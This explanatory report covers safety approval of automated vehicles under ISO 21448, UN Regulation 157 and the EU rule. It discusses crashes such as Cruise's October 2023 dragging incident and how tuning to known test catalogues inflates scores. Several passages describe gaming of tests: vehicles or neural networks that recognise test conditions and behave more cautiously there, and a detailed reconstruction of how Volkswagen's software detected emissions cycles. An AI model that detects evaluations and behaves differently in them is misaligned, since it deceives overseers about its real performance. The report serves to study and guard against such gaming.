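Suppose an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes hard on a motorway. No part has broken, and the software has run as its engineers wrote it. ISO (2022) uses this example in ISO 21448, its standard for such hazards. It calls the system's poor recognition of signs a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that lead to the mistake a triggering condition.

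ISO sorts scenarios by whether the developers know them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| System behaves safely | It brakes for a stationary car, as in the tests | It copes with a type of trailer that nobody tested |
| System behaves hazardously | It brakes for a sign that caused trouble in a test | It would brake for another sign, which no test car has yet passed |

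The same sign may be harmless to another manufacturer's car. A public catalogue of situations therefore can't show which of them are hazardous for a particular vehicle.

Developers first ask what might confuse the sensors or the planning software, then test their suspicions. If the system behaves hazardously, they can improve it, restrict its use or let it hand control to the driver. This reduces the known hazards. To find unknown ones, they need methods that can expose problems they didn't anticipate, such as long drives in ordinary traffic or randomised simulation. They can then work on the hazards they find.

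Developers can never show that no unknown hazards remain, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They set an acceptance criterion, for example no more than one dangerous false braking per million kilometres, and a validation target, which is the test result that would support the claim that they meet the criterion. By the rule of three, 3 million kilometres without such an event would be enough. If a test car dangerously brakes for a sign after 2 million kilometres and the engineers repair the software, they cannot simply continue the count from there, because the repaired version has not driven those kilometres.

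ISO 21448 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. It defines unreasonable risk in terms of "valid societal moral concepts", which leaves manufacturers and regulators to set the level. The standard is voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 157 requires auditors to be competent in its 2019 predecessor.

### The duty to manage all situations

Paragraph 5.1.1 of UN Regulation No. 157 requires an active lane keeping system to "manage all situations including failures" and to be free of unreasonable risk. The United Nations defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle would pose. If a car failed to react to a horse on the motorway, its manufacturer could not excuse the failure on the grounds that the regulation does not list horses.

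This gives an authority grounds to object to any kind of failure, but little help in finding one before approval. Nobody can test every situation, and a system can "manage" many of them by handing control back to the driver. The duty to avoid collisions is also narrower, covering only those that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". If another driver is coming the wrong way down the lane, for example, the system needs only a strategy aimed at making a collision less severe.

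The duty to obey local traffic rules is more specific. It covers hundreds of situations for which the regulation has no scenario, and an assessor can look up what the law requires in each. The EU's 2022 rule for driverless vehicles contains the same duty.

Paragraph 5.2.5.4 deals with conditions outside the regulation's specific collision rules. The United Nations accepts that a system may not fully control the risk there, but forbids it to switch off or unreasonably change its strategy. For example, the cut-in formula does not cover a car that cuts in and then brakes. The system may be unable to prevent a collision in that case, but it must keep trying to avoid one.

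Without this paragraph, a manufacturer could build a system that responded fully under the formula's conditions and stopped responding outside them. But the paragraph would not rule out a system that always braked too gently in unlisted situations, because that system would not have changed its strategy. An authority would have to object on other grounds, such as the requirement to perform as well as a competent and careful driver.

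The EU rule is stricter about changes of strategy. When a vehicle cuts in too closely or a pedestrian crosses too fast for the system to avoid a collision, the system may switch from avoiding the impact to reducing its severity. But the manufacturer must first show that the switch makes people safer, so the authority does not have to prove that the switch was unreasonable.

### What the Annex 4 audit can find

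For conditions that the authority does not test, the manufacturer has to demonstrate safety in the audit under Annex 4 of No. 157. The authority inspects a hazard analysis in which engineers trace possible harms back to their possible causes in the design, and trace parts of the design forward to the harms they could cause.

Starting from the harm is especially useful for finding unlisted situations, because nobody has to think of a traffic manoeuvre first. An engineer might begin with "the car moves while a person is touching it" and work back to a coat caught in a door, someone leaning on the bonnet, or a person lying under the car after a crash.

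The authority then makes spot checks. Suppose the analysis contains 200 hazards and the manufacturer's argument is faulty for five of them. If the authority picks ten hazards at random, it has only about a 23% chance of picking any of those five. A good auditor will do better by choosing hazards that look suspicious. But no spot check of the listed hazards can reveal a missing one, so the auditor also has to ask what the engineers left out.

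The authority also runs tests based on its audit findings. These tests must include objects that are difficult to detect and a simulated fault in at least one unit. The regulation rules out testing several simultaneous faults, so the authority has to rely on the manufacturer's analysis for a failure of both camera and radar. Even after a successful audit, the manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety.

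### Leaving the ODD and stopping

A manufacturer can avoid some unknown hazards by narrowing the ODD. A manufacturer that excludes snow does not need to know every way snow could cause camera errors, as long as the vehicle detects the snow and stops in time. Under the EU rule, an ADS must recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light, road markings and the type of road. It must also anticipate leaving its ODD.

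This works for conditions that sensors can measure. It helps much less with a strange event on a dry road at midday, when every measured condition is within the ODD. A manufacturer cannot exclude "anything unexpected", because the vehicle would have no way to check for it.

The United Nations gives roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck as examples of unplanned events in which a lane keeping system prompts the driver to take over. The system must make the warning more insistent within four seconds of the first prompt. If the driver does not respond, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre to stop the car, but no sooner than ten seconds after the first prompt. In a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once.

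At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the system should normally use in this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. The request therefore doesn't protect against a ladder 100 metres ahead, and the system has to brake or steer around it by itself.

The EU rule covers vehicles with no driver to take over, so they must stop by themselves in the safest possible place. They may set off again only after self-checks or an operator, on board or remote, confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. Stopping helps because the vehicle only has to detect that it can't handle a situation, not work out what is happening. But if the software classifies a dangerous situation as ordinary, it won't trigger the stop. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example on a level crossing.

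### What manufacturers report after approval

In-service monitoring means collecting and reporting safety data from vehicles after approval. No. 157 requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents, update vehicles where necessary and report critical incidents to the authorities, but sets no deadline for the reports. The European Commission's 2022 rule sets out what manufacturers must report and how soon.

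| What happened | When the manufacturer reports it |
|---|---|
| A collision with an injury needing medical help, an inflated airbag or damage above a threshold | Without delay |
| Driving outside the ODD, or failing to reach a safe stop when necessary | Within a month if the manufacturer needs to remedy it, and in the yearly report |
| A new safety-relevant scenario | Within a month if the manufacturer changes the system to deal with a significant safety problem, and in the yearly report |
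| Problems with communications, cybersecurity, users or maintenance, or a remote operator's involvement after a major failure | In the yearly report |

The yearly report must show that the vehicle performs on the road as the manufacturer claimed before approval. If a safety calculation assumed one hard cut-in per 1,000 hours and the vehicles meet one every 100 hours, the report should reveal the mistake.

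Suppose a driverless hospital shuttle hits a patient's trolley because its software predicted that the trolley would stop at the kerb, and a porter needs stitches. The manufacturer notifies the authorities without delay. The vehicle's data recorder must store the time, position and software version, so the engineers know which version to investigate. They reproduce the collision in simulation, change the software and add trolleys to their own scenarios. The manufacturer has to report the change within a month and describe the scenario it had not anticipated.

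If the update changes a function covered by the approval, the software needs a new identification number. The authority that approved the shuttle passes the yearly report to other authorities and the Commission. But the reporting rules don't require anyone to tell other shuttle manufacturers about the trolley or to add it to the regulation's list.

Under No. 185, manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. In 2026, participants were still arguing over how the guidance should explain this duty. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission and its research centre proposed that manufacturers should analyse every occurrence but need not correct the system each time. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed treating a performance problem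 as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was one.

Some filter is necessary, because a large fleet will produce thousands of trivial events. But observed frequency is a poor guide to a new kind of event. If an event has happened once in a million kilometres, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 40 million km to more than five per million km. A manufacturer could dismiss such an event as rare without enough evidence to know.

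SAE also pointed out a gap in No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of SAE's reading, the manufacturer does not have to report when a vehicle stops as intended but in an unsafe place, or when conflicts with other traffic occur during the stop.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Driverless taxis in the United States operate without type approval, but their failures show what the European and UN measures might catch. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

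The exact sequence was unusual, but its parts were foreseeable. A person hit by one car can land in front of another, and a person hit by a car can end up under it. The EU's list includes pedestrians who enter the lane, but not pedestrians thrown there by another car or trapped under the vehicle. A hazard analysis that started from the car moving while touching a person could have identified the danger.

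A fallback would not necessarily have helped, because the attempt to pull over was meant to make the situation safer. After an accident, the EU rule requires a vehicle to aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which may include moving to a safer place. The vehicle may not resume normal operation until an operator or self-checks confirm it is safe. But pulling over is not normal operation, and a self-check based on the same misclassified crash might have found nothing wrong.

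In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a comparable event could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a developer would have to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering one.

Cruise also omitted the dragging from its first crash report to NHTSA. It later admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. European authorities may request the data behind a manufacturer's report, but they won't know what to ask for unless they suspect that something is missing.

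### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin, Texas. The school district had counted 19 cases by early December, five of them after Waymo updated its software in November to fix the problem. In December, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles. The district reported more cases in January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, opened an inquiry.

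This situation was foreseeable, since children get on and off school buses every weekday. The sample table in the EU rule mentions school zones but not buses with stop signs, which are much less familiar in Europe. An authority applying the EU rule in Austin could still have relied on the duty to obey traffic rules. A catalogue derived from Texas traffic law would have included the case.

If the software determines that it may drive past the bus, it does not start a fallback. For the same reason, a manufacturer that searches its data for emergency braking and collisions may find nothing unusual. In Austin, much of the evidence came from cameras on the school buses. The cases after the first update suggest that a manufacturer should test many variations of a reported failure, such as buses on the other side of the road or partly hidden by traffic, before treating it as solved.

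### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many Waymo taxis stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo said its vehicles were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a remote worker for confirmation. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them.

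A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose ten workers can each answer 120 requests an hour, and each of 800 taxis normally makes one request an hour. The workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour in total, so they easily keep up. If a power cut makes every moving taxi send four requests an hour, the queue grows until about 500 taxis are waiting, because the remaining 300 then send only as many requests as the workers can answer.

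A dark traffic light is an obvious scenario to test, and a single vehicle could pass by stopping, asking for help and then crossing. The failure appeared only when hundreds of vehicles did this at once, and the scenarios in catalogues usually involve only one automated vehicle. Excluding dark signals from the ODD would not have prevented this, because the vehicles would still have stopped.

The EU rule comes closer to covering this case than its list of traffic scenarios suggests. It allows a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes, so European fleets could depend on remote staff in the same way. But if a system relies on remote help, the manufacturer must generate scenarios in which that help fails, and the authority must check cases such as an absent operator. An assessor could reasonably extend these requirements to an operator with 500 vehicles waiting.

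The reporting rules are weaker here, because a stoppage that involves no collision, major failure or exit from the ODD does not clearly belong to any category that the manufacturer must report within a month. Waymo said it would give its vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This should reduce the number of requests, but it does not show how the fleet would cope with a different event that disrupted many vehicles at once.

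### A child in Santa Monica

A more recent crash involved a situation that a catalogue would have contained. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, and was hit by a Waymo taxi. The child had minor injuries. Waymo reported that the taxi had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

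Waymo's figures imply that the taxi slowed by at least 18 km/h, so it may or may not have achieved the 20 km/h reduction that the EU's list requires for hidden pedestrians.

The comparison with a human driver assumes that the human would have been driving at the same speed. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier because children were arriving at school and parked cars blocked the view. The EU rule's general duty to anticipate the behaviour of pedestrians, including hidden ones, covers this, but it gives authorities no numerical pass mark. A manufacturer that focused on the listed requirement would work mainly on how hard the vehicle brakes after the child appears.

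### How much "reasonably foreseeable" excuses

The EU rule requires an ADS to handle all "reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios" in its ODD. Critics can object that the word "foreseeable" excuses manufacturers in the cases where a catalogue offers no protection, because after a strange crash a company can always argue that nobody could have predicted it.

Regulators can reply that no approval can guarantee more. An authority cannot check how a vehicle responds to a situation that neither the authority nor the manufacturer has imagined. If the law required perfect behaviour in such situations, no manufacturer could honestly claim to comply. Human drivers do not have to meet that standard to get a licence.

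The reply is sound, but how much the phrase excuses depends on how precisely an authority describes the event. It is easy to foresee that a person might be under the vehicle after a collision, even though nobody could have predicted that a particular car would throw a particular pedestrian in front of a Cruise taxi at a certain angle. At the more general level, which is roughly that of a functional scenario, none of the four incidents was novel. The Commission's definition of critical scenarios supports this broader reading, because it includes unexpected conditions with an "exceptionally low probability of occurrence".

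Authorities can also demand safe behaviour without predicting the event that will make it necessary. For example, a rule could require a vehicle to stay still after a collision until it has established that nobody is underneath. This would apply whether the person was thrown there, fell or crawled. Such rules have drawbacks, since a stationary car can block an ambulance, but they do not require authorities to list every possible crash.

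Once a situation has occurred, it should count as foreseeable for every manufacturer. That is fair only if other manufacturers can find out about it, but the EU rule sends reports of such situations only to authorities and the Commission.

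## How optimising for a known test suite raises scores without raising safety

A developer can run a known catalogue thousands of times before an approval authority runs any of it. The score usually rises over those runs, and part of the rise may be a real improvement in safety. The rest can arise because the developer picks the version that happened to score best, tunes the vehicle until it just meets the pass criterion, trains the software on the test scenarios or close copies of them, or ends up with a vehicle that detects tests and behaves differently in them.

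### What the gap is made of

Let S be the share of catalogue scenarios that a software version passes. Let R be the share of situations in its ODD that it can be expected to handle safely, with common situations counting for more than rare ones. The gap is S − R. A third number, C, helps to explain it. C is the share the version would pass if someone wrote a very large number of further scenarios in the same way as the listed ones. Then

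S − R = (S − C) + (C − R)

The second part, C − R, is the mismatch between catalogue and road. The situations in the catalogue may differ from those in real traffic, or a result that would injure someone may still meet the catalogue's pass criterion.

The first part, S − C, depends on which scenarios happened to get onto the list. If the developer chose the version without looking at its score, this difference averages zero and is ordinary sampling error. If the developer chose the version because of its score, the difference is positive on average, and that average is the selection effect. The full gap is therefore

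S − R = sampling error + selection effect + mismatch

Suppose a version of the driving system passes 95% of the catalogue, 90% of new scenarios written in the same way, and 84% of the situations it encounters on the road. Testing on the new scenarios would expose only five of the 11 points between the catalogue and road pass rates, because the new scenarios use the same dummies, empty backgrounds and pass criteria as the old ones.

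The gap can also be negative, since test lists contain a higher share of hard cases than normal driving does. A vehicle that passes 95% of dangerous cut-ins may handle 99.99% of all situations safely. The evidence for overfitting is therefore a rise in S without a similar rise in R, not the size of the gap alone.

| Route | Driving example | Does it need intent? | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
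| Selecting the best of many versions | A team runs 100 versions through the same 200 scenarios and releases the top scorer | No | Selection effect |
| Tuning to the pass boundary | Engineers delay braking until the vehicle only just passes | No, though a developer can do it knowingly | Mostly mismatch |
| Training on the tests or close copies | Perception software learns from footage of the dummy that the authority uses | No, though a developer can do it knowingly | Selection effect if the software learns single tests; mismatch if it learns what all the tests share |
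| Test recognition | The vehicle brakes earlier when its surroundings look like a test track | Yes for a purpose-built switch; no for a habit learned from data | Mismatch |

### The best of 100 equal versions

Imagine a catalogue of 200 pass-or-fail scenarios and a company with 100 versions of its software. All the versions are equally good, with a true pass rate of 90%. Each will pass about 180 scenarios, with a standard error of

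√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best version scores about 95% by chance. Any single version has only a 0.8% chance of passing at least 190 of the 200 scenarios, but there is a 56% chance that at least one of the 100 will. With a pass mark of 95%, the company would probably have a version that passed, although none was good enough.

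The winner is no worse than the other 99, so releasing it does no harm in itself. The danger is that the authority or the company's own managers will believe the 95% and stop looking for faults.

The effect grows slowly with the number of versions. The best of ten would score about 93%, and the best of a thousand about 96%. A larger catalogue reduces the effect. With 20,000 scenarios, the best of 100 versions would score only about 90.5%.

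The same problem arises when an authority requires a vehicle to pass every test. A version with a true pass rate of 99% has a 13% chance of passing all 200 scenarios. If a company has ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes them all is 76%.

The calculation assumes that the 200 results of one version are independent. If the scenarios come in 50 groups of four near-copies that always pass or fail together, the catalogue effectively contains only 50 tests. The standard error doubles to 4.2 points, and the best of 100 versions scores nearly 99%.

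It also assumes that the versions pass and fail independently. Real versions share most of their code, so they tend to fail the same scenarios. If the scores of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the selection effect shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the best version scores about 91.7% instead of 95%. But the correlation also means that chance can raise all the scores together. If the list happens to suit the company's design, all 100 versions may score around 93%, and comparing them with each other won't show that the scores are inflated.

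Real versions also differ in quality. If their true pass rates vary about as much as their luck does, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average version is real. It then makes sense to choose the winner, as long as the company expects it to do worse on new scenarios.

### How repeated testing uses up a catalogue

Engineers usually look at what failed, change the software and run the catalogue again, so each version depends on earlier results. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, and it can make a test set unreliable much faster than testing 100 versions written in advance would.

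If the company does fix its versions in advance, a test set lasts a long time. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of random scenarios n that is enough to estimate the pass rates of m versions, all to within τ and with 95% confidence:

n = ln(40m) / (2τ²)

With a margin of 5 points, 100 versions require about 1,660 scenarios and 10,000 versions about 2,580, so a hundredfold increase in versions requires only about 55% more scenarios.

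This guarantee fails when the developer uses earlier scores to design each new version, because each score carries some information about the particular scenarios on the list. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) shows that if the tester reports exact scores, the number of scenarios needed may then grow in proportion to the number of versions.

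Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the effect with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 cases for training and 10,000 for testing, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept 500 variables that happened to correlate with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then combined them into a predictor that scored over 63% on the reused test cases.

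The design of the experiment implies that each chosen variable alone agreed with the test labels only about 50.6% of the time. But the analyst had kept only variables that happened by chance to agree more than half the time, and combining 500 of them produced an apparent gain of 13 points. A driving team could do something similar by trying thousands of small changes to its braking thresholds and keeping those that raise the catalogue score.

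Dwork and colleagues also described Thresholdout, a method that makes a test set last longer. If a result on the test set is close to the result on the training data, the analyst receives only a confirmation. Otherwise the analyst receives the test result with random noise added. In the experiment this prevented the overfitting, because the analyst learned much less about the test cases from each query. An authority that tells a manufacturer only "pass" or "fail" similarly reveals less than one that hands over a full recording of every failed run. If the catalogue is public, withholding the recordings achieves little, because the manufacturer can produce them itself.

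These results describe the worst case, and few engineering teams exploit every score so thoroughly. They also assume that the test cases are drawn at random from the situations that matter. If the cases are not random draws, even a perfectly protected catalogue could match those situations poorly.

### Tuning to the pass boundary

A pass-or-fail result doesn't record how good or bad the outcome was. The EU's list requires a vehicle to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h when a hidden pedestrian steps out. Suppose two versions of a vehicle approach at 60 km/h. Version A hits the dummy at 39 km/h in every run. Version B hits it at 25 km/h in nine runs out of ten and at 41 km/h in the tenth. Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so B's average is less than half of A's, but a company that counts only passes will release A because it passes every run and B fails one in ten.

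Engineers have legitimate reasons to design a vehicle that only just passes a test. A vehicle that brakes earlier will brake more often for pedestrians who were never going to step out, which annoys passengers and can cause a rear-end collision. If the test sets a minimum and complaints push engineers towards later braking, the vehicle may end up only just meeting that minimum.

It then has no margin when conditions are worse than in the test. If version A brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry track, it needs about 10 metres to slow from 60 to 39 km/h. On a wet road where it can brake at only 5 m/s², it is still travelling at 48 km/h after the same 10 metres.

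### Learning the test and recognising it

Track tests are particularly easy for software to learn. In *Testing predictive automated driving systems*, Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues (2022) reported on testing an automated research car at a French proving ground. The dummies moved stiffly in straight lines, had a standard appearance, and appeared one at a time against an empty background. The researchers concluded that this strict repetition can lead to "tailored solutions" that AI systems easily learn. They considered public roads less prone to the problem because nobody controls the conditions there.

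They based this judgement on experience and did not measure how much worse a car trained on dummies performs in traffic. But one of their results does show how little a high score can reveal. Their car, which had software for predicting what other road users would do, earned full marks in every test that resembled Euro NCAP's. In the cyclist tests, however, a car without this software could have done equally well, because the dummy never did anything that needed predicting.

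A developer may train on the tests without knowing it, for example if a supplier includes footage of the standard test dummy in a general collection of pedestrian images. Varying the speeds and gaps can expose software that has memorised particular runs, but not software that has learned to brake for the dummy's outline.

The features that make a track test easy to learn could also allow a vehicle to recognise it. A developer could deliberately write software that drives more cautiously when it detects an empty track with a single dummy, much as Volkswagen wrote software that cleaned the exhaust properly only during emissions tests.

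A neural network could learn the same behaviour without anyone intending it. In track recordings, nearly every pedestrian near the lane steps out, whereas very few do in ordinary traffic. A network trained on both may learn to predict a crossing when its surroundings look like a track, and brake sooner there. Its developers might notice the good test results but not the reason for them.

### Goodhart's law

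All four routes are examples of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. A later version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

How much harm this does depends on what separates the measure from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model:

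M = G + ξ

The catalogue score is the measure, performance on the road is the goal, and the discrepancy is the difference between them. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, as the effect of luck roughly does in a large catalogue, Goodhart's law is weak, and high scorers still tend to be better than average. If extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme differences in quality, the relationship can reverse at the top, so that the versions with the very highest scores tend to be worse on the road.

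For example, a company might have 100 versions of its driving software. Ninety-nine score between 85% and 95% in the catalogue and do about equally well in traffic. The other has learned to react to features of the test track, and scores 99% in the catalogue but 70% on the road. The company would have a 1% chance of releasing that version if it picked at random, but would certainly release it if it picked the top scorer.

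Manheim and Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. These roughly match the four routes. In the regressional mechanism, a winning score is partly luck. In the extremal mechanism, optimisation pushes a system into a range where the measure and the goal no longer correlate, as when a car brakes so late that it passes with no margin. The causal mechanism involves a feature that accompanies success without producing it, such as the outline of a dummy. In the adversarial mechanism, someone games the measure.

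### Where engineers spend their time

A test also affects which problems a company works on. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how to pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. A developer similarly has to divide its engineers' time between the listed scenarios, which the authority scores, and everything else.

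In the simplest version of the model, with no errors in measurement, the best reward for the measured task is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ is the benefit of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is the amount by which extra work on one task raises the cost of doing more of the other. C₂₂ is the rate at which the cost of doing more of the unmeasured task rises as the person works on it.

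Suppose extra work on unlisted situations improves safety twice as much as extra work on listed ones, so B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 2, and let C₂₂ be 1. If both kinds of work compete for the same engineers, C₁₂ is positive. The best reward for listed results is then 0.4 when C₁₂ is 0.3, and zero when C₁₂ is 0.5. If work on the listed scenarios makes the other work easier, for instance because both benefit from a better sensor, C₁₂ is negative. The best reward rises to 1.6 when C₁₂ is −0.3.

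Stronger rewards for results on listed scenarios can therefore reduce safety even if every test is perfectly accurate. An authority can hardly stop requiring vehicles to pass tests, but it can also reward work on unlisted situations, for example by making approval depend on a serious hazard analysis. A carmaker has more reason than the teacher in the example to care about what the test leaves out, because a crash may lead to recalls, lawsuits and lost customers. This incentive is weaker for rare failures, which may not be discovered for years.

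### When working towards the test improves safety

Optimising for a test is useful if the listed scenarios cause much of the real harm and the fixes also work outside the exact test runs. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the driver fails to, meets both conditions for rear-end collisions. It is much simpler than an ADS, but enough cars have it for researchers to compare test results with crashes. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* covers 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. It found that automatic emergency braking halves rear-end crashes and has improved over time.

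The improvement did not extend equally to all situations outside the tests. *Braking Bad Automatic Emergency Braking Absent When You Need It Most* (2022), from the American motoring organisation AAA, reported on AAA's tests at speeds above the 12 and 25 mph then standard. At 30 mph, four cars avoided a stationary vehicle in 17 of 20 runs. According to Streetsblog USA's *Study Automatic Emergency Braking Systems Fail at Deadliest Crash Speeds* (2022), they did so only about 30% of the time at 40 mph and prevented none of the crashes at intersections.

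This drop is consistent with tuning to the test speeds but does not prove it. A car needs about 2.6 times as much distance to brake to a stop from 40 mph as from 25, so any system with limited sensor range would do worse at the higher speed. Newer cars have closed much of the gap. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking* found that 2024 models avoided every forward collision at up to 35 mph, compared with 51% for models from 2017 and 2018. Autobody News' *Automakers Improve Automatic Emergency Braking, But Gaps Remain* reports that by then the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that rates cars, had raised its own test speeds to 31, 37 and 43 mph. Some of the progress may therefore have been preparation for the new test, though drivers benefit from it either way.

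Pedestrian braking shows more clearly how the benefit depends on the choice of scenarios. IIHS introduced a daylight test in 2019 and tied its safety awards to the results. Within two years, the share of models offering the technology rose from three in five to nearly nine in ten. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than the same models without it. But there was no difference on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or higher, or when the car was turning.

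IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that only four of 23 vehicles earned the top rating in the night test IIHS added that year, although 19 of the 23 had earned one of the top two ratings in the daylight test. A good daylight score was therefore a poor guide to performance at night. About three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, so the daylight test didn't cover most of them. These results aren't evidence of deliberate tuning, because cameras work less well in the dark whatever the developer does.

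In AAA's tests, the share of night-time collisions that cars avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. But when AAA dressed the dummy in high-visibility clothing, the results ranged from better avoidance to a complete failure to detect it. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes a similar problem. A general fix for detecting people at night should also have worked for road workers, who wear such clothing so that drivers will see them.

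A similar difference appeared at intersections in November 2026. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that four 2026 models all avoided a crash in standardised left-turn tests, but three of them crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. Four cars are a small sample, and the other vehicle's turn may have been harder to handle than the standardised one. Still, a buyer could not have told from the standardised results alone which car would avoid a crash in the other test.

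## What happened when carmakers knew the test

Carmakers have been preparing for published emissions and crash tests for decades, so there is far more evidence about those tests than about scenario tests for automated driving. Volkswagen deliberately cheated with its emissions software. In many other cases nobody needed to cheat, because engineers put their effort into what the testers measured.

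### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

In a laboratory emissions test, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a speed prescribed for each second. The American FTP-75 cycle lasts 31 minutes, covers 17.8 km and averages 34 km/h. Regulators publish such cycles in full.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the detection routine from engine software and technical documents, which they obtained from Volkswagen's repair portal and from enthusiasts who modify their cars. The routine, labelled "acoustic condition", treated a drive as a possible test if the temperatures and air pressure at the start were within a wide normal range. It then checked for signs that ruled a test out.

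The most informative sign was how far the car had travelled by a given time. The software stored pairs of curves that set upper and lower limits on this distance for the official cycles. Once the distance had fallen outside every pair of limits, the car could not be on any of those cycles. For example, a car on a motorway at 120 km/h covers 10 km in five minutes, while a car driving at the average speed of the FTP-75 covers less than 3 km.

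The earliest software in which Contag and colleagues found this check dates from May 2007. By 2009 the number of pairs was rising from seven to ten. One of the later pairs was loose enough to fit ten different official cycles, so many ordinary drives would have fitted it too. For the loose pairs, the software therefore also checked the steering. If the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for a second, the software treated the car as not being tested, because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

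When the software determined that a car was not being tested, it switched the engine to settings that cleaned the exhaust less thoroughly. The cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen had an engineering reason to do this, because reducing nitrogen oxides produces more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general said the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles instead of the required 120,000.

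The software had to avoid mistaking a test for ordinary driving, but the manufacturer lost little if it mistook a gentle drive for a test, because the car then ran cleanly for a while. General Motors had exploited the same asymmetry in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995, using only the air conditioning as a signal. Laboratories then tested cars with it off, so the engine switched to a dirtier setting whenever it was on. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

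Contag and colleagues also searched 926 versions of engine software automatically and found a potential defeat device, the legal term for such a mechanism, in 406 of them. The search covered only the files they could get, so the proportion may differ among cars on the road. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X. Both carmakers bought their engine computers from Bosch, and the researchers found strong evidence that Bosch had created both devices and that the carmakers had enabled them.

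### What three cars on the road revealed

The reconstruction came after the scandal. A small measurement project had exposed the cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned it from West Virginia University, with an award of about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on five California routes covering motorways, city streets and hilly country roads. They also drove one car for nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also went through the FTP-75 cycle in a laboratory run by the California regulator. The two cars with high emissions were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study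 found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not part of the laboratory comparison | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on the hilly route |

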